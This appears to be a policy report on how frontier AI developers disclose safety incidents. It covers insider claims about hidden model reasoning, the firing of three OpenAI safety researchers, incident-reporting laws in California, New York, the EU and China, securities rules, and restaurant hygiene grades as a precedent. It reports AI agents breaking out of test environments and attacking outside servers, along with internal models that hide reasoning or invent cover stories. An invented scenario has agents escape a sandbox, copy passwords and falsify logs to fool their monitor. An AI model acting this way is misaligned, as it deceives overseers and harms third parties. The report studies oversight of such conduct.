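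In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, 1,489 people estimated the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, so Nanda's figure is ordinary and Irving's is far above the middle. But only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, so the survey has its own selection problem. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports an estimate of 70% from Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Estimates ranging from 10% to 70% show serious concern, but they can't be treated as measurements.

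The Axios report of 24 November makes more claims about past events. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies.

| Claim | Kind | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than released ones | Fact | An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
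| Some internal models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story | Fact | None for the particular models, which the sources don't name |
| Staff are debating whether to stop releasing or training models | Fact | The companies' quoted replies don't deny it |
| Many employees think the models can't be released safely | Fact about opinion | No count |
| Executives will put profit before safety | Prediction | None yet |

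The claim about hidden reasoning matters most and is the hardest to test. Without knowing which company, model or experiment the sources meant, an evaluator can't repeat the test and neither company can properly rebut the claim. Having two dozen sources protects against one person's grudge or invention, but less so against a shared misunderstanding, since many of them may have seen the same results or heard about them from the same colleague.

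The companies also disclosed some new information in response to the report. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A hearing under oath would allow follow-up questions, but sources who need anonymity might refuse to attend.

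### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all safety researchers. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, and Wang was a co-author.

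The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI Slack channel and helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

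Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had complained inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property.

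On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company began investigating a leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

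All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The reasons below are the ones they say OpenAI gave them in person.

| Researcher | Reason given | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He shared no confidential information |
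| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

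OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. It said that the investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment. A spokeswoman later said that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which makes it harder to understand what Wang did wrong.

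The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether any of it reached The Information. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies being the source of the leak. If the disappearing messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence.

The circumstances fit both accounts. A search for a leak could have led OpenAI to some of its most outspoken safety researchers because they were among the employees who talked most to outsiders, but the company could also have used a leak investigation as cover for silencing critics. Mowshowitz says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier said that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. His account is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about these three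 people. Better evidence would be a written finding that someone independent could check, or records showing how OpenAI treated less critical employees who had done the same things.

### Authorised contact and leaks

Permission to speak to an evaluator can depend on the person, the subject, the channel and the date. Northmoor's engineer might be free to tell visiting researchers in the office that an agent turned off its monitor. If she answered their next question on a private app, they would learn the same kind of fact, but the company would have no record of it. If she wrote to one of them after the contract ended, Northmoor could call it a leak.

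Greenblatt's two roles made this harder. He was a METR contractor on an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, and was also publicly campaigning for limits on how companies design models. A detail about a model's reasoning might have been relevant to the investigation but still confidential when he was campaigning, so a researcher talking to him about both would have needed very clear instructions.

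Anthropic's rule is clearer. It tells staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, which include model architectures. But Balesni and Korbak were worried about architecture specifically, because a new design might make a model's reasoning unreadable. Under this rule, an employee with that concern could probably describe the resulting loss of monitoring but not the design that caused it.

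In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI did this partly by limiting which employees Apollo Research can talk to in its November pilot. That makes accidental breaches less likely, but it also gives the company more control over which warnings evaluators hear. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the embedded evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever access their contracts give them.

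### How much weight testimony can bear

Insiders are often the best source on what people in a company knew, intended and warned about, because official documents tend to record the decision and leave out the argument. Their accounts are most credible when someone with a reason to disagree confirms them. For example, Korbak said there had been a dispute over METR's access, and OpenAI acknowledged Glaese's concern about intellectual property. Robinson's account of the culture is harder to confirm, but he took part in enough launches to have seen a pattern.

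Balesni was arguing for readable reasoning by August, before the leak investigation began, so resentment over his dismissal can't explain that concern. Resentment could still affect his account of why OpenAI fired him, since someone who has just lost a job has a reason to describe the employer's conduct as retaliation.

Employees with shares may keep quiet to protect the price, or exaggerate how powerful the technology is to make the company look valuable. Elite researchers are unusually free to speak because rivals would hire them and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). The job market gives much less protection to a contractor with the same concern.

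Testimony is poor evidence of how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent or why. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 employees. At one, 300 think the company is reckless, but only one in 30 of them speaks out because the rest are afraid. At the other, 30 think so, and one in three speaks out. The public hears from ten people at each company.

Petitions give a rough minimum for how many employees share a concern. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a call for the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Some employees surely agreed without signing, and some signers may think their own employer is behaving well.

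An anonymous survey run by an outside body would give a better answer, especially if it covered events inside the companies as well as employees' fears. The outside body could, for instance, ask whether staff had seen a safety warning overruled in the past year, and publish the response rate for each company. METR has already surveyed 349 technical workers about how they use AI, so questions about ignored warnings would be a fairly small addition.

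## What the law makes developers report

A legal duty to report applies whether or not employees choose to speak out or the developer gives outside evaluators access. But developers mostly report to an authority, which may not be free to share the information with the public.

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report safety incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. China has rules for AI services offered to the public, and American securities law covers any developer that sells shares on the stock market.

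| Regime | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, anonymised yearly incident figures | Up to $1 million per violation |
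| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | Usually nothing about a single incident | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks and a yearly report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
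| China, generative AI measures | Providers of AI services to the public | Illegal content | Promptly | The relevant authorities | Lists of registered services | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |
| United States, securities law | Companies with publicly traded shares | Facts important to investors | In the prospectus and regular reports; four business days for some events | The SEC | Nearly everything filed | SEC penalties and investors' lawsuits |

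### California's SB 53

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. The $500 million revenue test for large developers uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates.

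Earlier, stricter drafts of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns.

#### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards, assesses whether a model has reached a risk threshold, and applies safeguards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It must also cover internal governance, responses to incidents and the security of unreleased model weights.

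The duty to follow the framework is probably the most important part of the law, because a developer that breaks its own commitments now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, where before it risked only its reputation. But the developer still writes those commitments, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists its contents, including the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

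Developers may redact trade secrets and details related to cybersecurity or national security. Glassman points out in *California's SB 53* that they must explain what they removed and keep the unredacted material for at least five years. Readers can't check whether a redaction was honest, but an investigator could do so later using the retained material.

#### What developers must file in confidence

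Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

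A developer must report a reportable incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both periods start at discovery, so they give a company no reason to look for incidents sooner. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, and that delay would not have broken this rule even if the incident had been reportable.

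The report can be very short. According to the section of the law reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The section doesn't require the cause or the remedy, which other developers would most need to know.

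Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing. Developers file these summaries and their incident reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, which also accepts incident reports from the public. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's.

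Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. A worse problem is that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to do, so a developer that studies its internal risks less thoroughly has less to report.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face a much weaker threat of penalties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for developers' staff, quotes a penalty clause that names only large developers.

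#### What reaches the public

Incident reports, summaries on internal use and covered employees' reports to the state are all exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The office may send incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It has no authority to warn other developers exposed to the same fault.

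The public instead gets a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

So few companies are known to be covered that anonymity is difficult. If the first report describes a single incident in any detail, readers will guess which company was involved, but if it gives only a total, they will learn very little. A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report serious incidents, or that the definition of a reportable incident excluded them.

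### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53. It applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

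The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains the Act's requirements in more detail. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code and following it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

| Type of incident under the code | Time to report |
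|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories have to keep investigating after the first report. They send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and state what the company did or recommends doing about it. An EU regulator should therefore learn much more about a reported incident than California's emergency office does.

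The code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (four working weeks) of access. OpenAI gave its outside testers no more than three weeks with GPT-5.

The public sees almost none of what the AI Office receives, because Article 78 of the Act requires regulators to protect confidential information. But it lets them share some information with regulators in other countries. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that this could help American authorities, who may not receive the same reports under their own laws.

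OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, in which its agents flooded the library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the Australian access, and outsiders depend on the company for that information.

#### The Commission's powers and plans

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to evaluate a model, investigate suspected failures and impose fines. For a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

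The Commission appears close to using these powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked the companies for information and was assessing their replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European organisations, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments.

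The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This reading is sensible because the exemption has little purpose once a model being tested attacks someone else's servers. However, Europe's courts haven't ruled on it.

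### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the amended act as close to SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and without some of California's whistleblower protections. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and their frameworks must contain more detail than California requires.

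Illinois has also passed a law. The state's emergency management agency will administer the rules in consultation with the attorney general, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three laws are similar enough that a developer could probably use one framework for all of them, but a single incident might require three separate filings.

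The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

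SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, if the Office of Emergency Services designates one. The federal rule must be equivalent to California's or stricter, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. If a developer chooses the federal rule and breaks it, that would count as a violation of SB 53. Developers would still have to report incidents, but without filing duplicates.

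### China

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, deal with illegal content. Since August 2023, they have applied to companies that offer AI-generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the fault (for instance by retraining the model) and report to the authorities.

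Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but not their test results.

The measures don't apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering to the public, which excludes most of the internal deployment that worries Western evaluators. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents could fill part of the gap. Since November 2025, they have required ordinary network operators to report sufficiently serious incidents within four hours, a much shorter deadline than any in the American or European AI rules. But the cybersecurity rules concern damage to networks and data, so they probably wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer without causing such damage.

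### What a prospectus has to tell investors

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a prospectus with the SEC. The rules for a prospectus require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, but they don't mention AI safety. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

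Anthropic therefore had to disclose safety matters that could affect the value of its shares. A model that harmed people could bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers. New laws or Anthropic's own safety commitments could delay releases. Investors would also want to know about any investigation that threatened the business.

Safety reports cover dangers to the public, which may not matter to investors. Researchers may learn a great deal about a model's behavior from an agent that escapes and does no damage, but if the escape costs the company nothing, investors may not need to hear about it. A contract dispute could matter far more to them. The difference grows with the company's value, because an incident has to be worse to affect the share price. Even the maximum SB 53 penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

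A prospectus is more reliable than a system card in one respect, because investors who buy the shares can sue if it contains a false statement or omits a material fact, and the company has few defences. A company also risks being sued if it describes a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on the grounds that its filings had warned of possible privacy failures after staff had already discovered one.

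A listed company must also announce a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the SEC defines such an incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems, the developer might not have to announce it under this rule unless the agents had also compromised some of its own systems.

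### The first year in California

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of SB 53, and the law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

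*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, doesn't settle that question. It mainly offers guidance on implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to the organisations concerned, with one writer now at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI.

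One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody has the job of checking. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but its prediction has been right so far.

#### The Midas Project's accusation

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) was a public one, not a formal complaint to the state.

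OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model is also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

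Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxy measures.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it published the clarification along with the model, too late for anyone to judge beforehand whether the framework allowed the release. If developers can resolve unclear promises in their own favour at that point, making the promises binding achieves much less than it seems to. The episode also shows one benefit of compulsory publication, because The Midas Project made its case by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published.

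The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public since.

#### Investigations under older laws

State officials have mostly relied on laws that aren't about AI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026) describes his inquiry into sexual images that xAI's chatbot generated without people's consent.

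California attorney general Rob Bonta is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He has spoken about the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He also has leverage from the binding security commitments OpenAI made to his office when it restructured in 2025.

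Other states have also sought information from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of attorneys general demanded information from it, saying it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A subpoena can obtain far more than SB 53's four fields, but officials can send one only after they know that something has happened. In this case they knew because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed it publicly.

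### A break-out with no injuries

Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer, has a second incident. On 2 June its agents, running on an unreleased model, are taking a hacking test. They find a flaw in the test environment, reach the internet, break into a server at a Dutch software company and copy a file of passwords. They also alter their activity logs so that Northmoor's monitor doesn't notice. Staff discover all this on 5 June. Nobody is hurt, and the Dutch company changes its passwords.

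#### Under California law

Northmoor must first determine whether the model counts as a frontier model, since SB 53's incident rules don't cover models trained with less computing power. This example assumes that it does, so the lawyers then go through the four definitions.

| Critical safety incident | Does the break-out qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, leading to death or injury | No. The weights stayed where they were and nobody was hurt |
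| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The damage is far below $1 billion and there were no casualties |
| Loss of control, leading to death or injury | No. Northmoor lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception that gets round the developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Perhaps |

Whether the fourth definition covers the break-out depends on two points, one of which is the exception for tests. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) summarises the definition as covering deception "outside of testing", which would exclude the break-out. Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exception, for tests designed to elicit deception. Northmoor designed its test to measure hacking and never asked the agents to falsify their logs, so on this reading the exception doesn't apply.

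Northmoor would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI believes no developer can judge this with confidence. Northmoor's lawyers would point out that the agents took one file from one small company. They could add that state officials had found that a far larger attack, by about 700 agents, fell below the threshold. They would very probably advise Northmoor that it need not report.

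If Northmoor reported anyway, the deadline would be 20 June. The filing could read: "2 June. A model deceived its developer to get round controls. During a security test it altered its logs and entered an outside server. Internal use: yes." The answer would probably be the same under New York's law, because its definition follows California's. If a report were due there, Northmoor would have until 8 June.

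#### Under EU law

The EU would first have to establish that the Act covers a model Northmoor has never sold. The Act would cover it under the Commission official's view, because the model got out and affected a company in the EU. Northmoor could dispute this, but its position would be much weaker if a released model had also taken part. LawAI argues that the Act covers the whole Hugging Face incident, including the internal model's part in it, because the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July.

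The event must also meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property looks relevant here, and lawyers generally take property to mean physical objects. Copying a password file damages nothing physical, so Northmoor would not have to report it under the literal wording of the Act.

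The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks. The Code of Practice requires signatories to report such a breach if their model led to it, directly or indirectly. LawAI thinks this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But nobody has defined "serious", and Northmoor's agents escaped their isolation and falsified records on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's did.

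If Northmoor has signed the code, the cautious choice is to report by 10 June. Reporting would carry little risk, since act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the company fixed the fault on 30 June, its final report, including the root cause, would be due by 29 August.

#### Whether the public would learn Northmoor's name

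Neither law would make Northmoor's name public. If Northmoor filed nothing in California, the state's yearly total would not include the incident. If it did file, the state office would have to remove the name before publishing anything. The AI Office would know who was responsible, but the public would probably find out only if the Commission took formal action.

The Dutch company could announce the break-in, as Hugging Face did, but it might not know whose agents were responsible. It could also file a report in California as a member of the public, but officials would be free to ignore it. Northmoor's name would therefore most likely come from Northmoor itself or from someone who works there.

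LawAI recommends that California widen its definition of a reportable incident to include any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone is harmed, and any case in which a model gets round its developer's controls. Developers can observe these events, so they wouldn't have to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting them. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power went into them, and developers would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Under these rules, Northmoor would have to report by 20 June. The state would publish anonymised lessons from such reports, but LawAI also wants it to have the power to investigate incidents and publish its findings.

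In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Legislature will have to amend SB 53 to extend the list of reportable incidents.

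## What disclosure did in other industries

California's and the EU's reporting rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Restaurants, hospitals, factories and airlines have had similar schemes for decades, and economists have studied some of them closely. Disclosure often changed what companies did, but it is harder to show that these changes made people safer, and later research has cast doubt on the best-known finding that they did.

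### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest health inspection, starting in January 1998. Scores of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

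*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Cities in the county began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards on different dates, and inspectors came at random times, so at any moment in 1998 some restaurants had to display a card, some could choose to, and some had no card yet. Compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in 5.7% more, or nearly $15,000 a year, while one with a C took in 1% less. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

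Restaurants' hygiene scores also rose by 3.25 points where displaying grade cards was voluntary. That seems to support Grossman and Milgrom's argument that sellers will disclose without a law, but Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected the cards to become compulsory. AI developers that publish safety frameworks shortly before a legal deadline may likewise be responding to the coming requirement.

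The raw scores greatly overstated the effect of the cards. The average rose from about 75 to 90, but Jin and Leslie estimate that two changes in the scoring rules account for roughly 10 of those 15 points. Comparing AI scorecards from different years can lead to the same mistake if their indicators differ.

#### The dispute over illness

The fall in hospital admissions made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified.

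Ho and colleagues had planned to build on the finding in a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used records from 1995 to 1999. The longer period included a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked a few years before the grades began and was apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found an equally large "effect" of grades, although no county there had introduced them.

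In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. They accept that the decline in Los Angeles is clear only when compared with central and northern California, but suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene across southern California. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, so the outbreak looks like the better explanation.

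Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness in the hospital data to rule out another explanation for the higher scores, that inspectors had become more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Without that evidence, it is less certain that kitchens got cleaner.

Other research gives reasons to worry about the grades themselves. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that differences between inspectors made New York's grades unreliable. In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. With so many restaurants holding the top grade, it doesn't help diners much in choosing between them.

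These grades are the closest precedent for AI scorecards, but they are based on inspections, of which the county carried out about 75,000 in 2003, while most AI scorecards grade documents. Diners also see the card as they decide where to eat, whereas a company choosing an AI model would have to look for its developer's safety grade. Where a grade appears can matter a good deal. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with Yelp, a review site, to post San Francisco's hygiene scores next to restaurants' listings. Purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when the site added a warning message.

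Leslie doubted that the restaurant result would apply everywhere. In an article from the business school where he taught (Stanford GSB, 2005), he pointed out that health insurers' customers want different things, and that insurers might try to earn a good grade even if its criteria were wrong for those customers.

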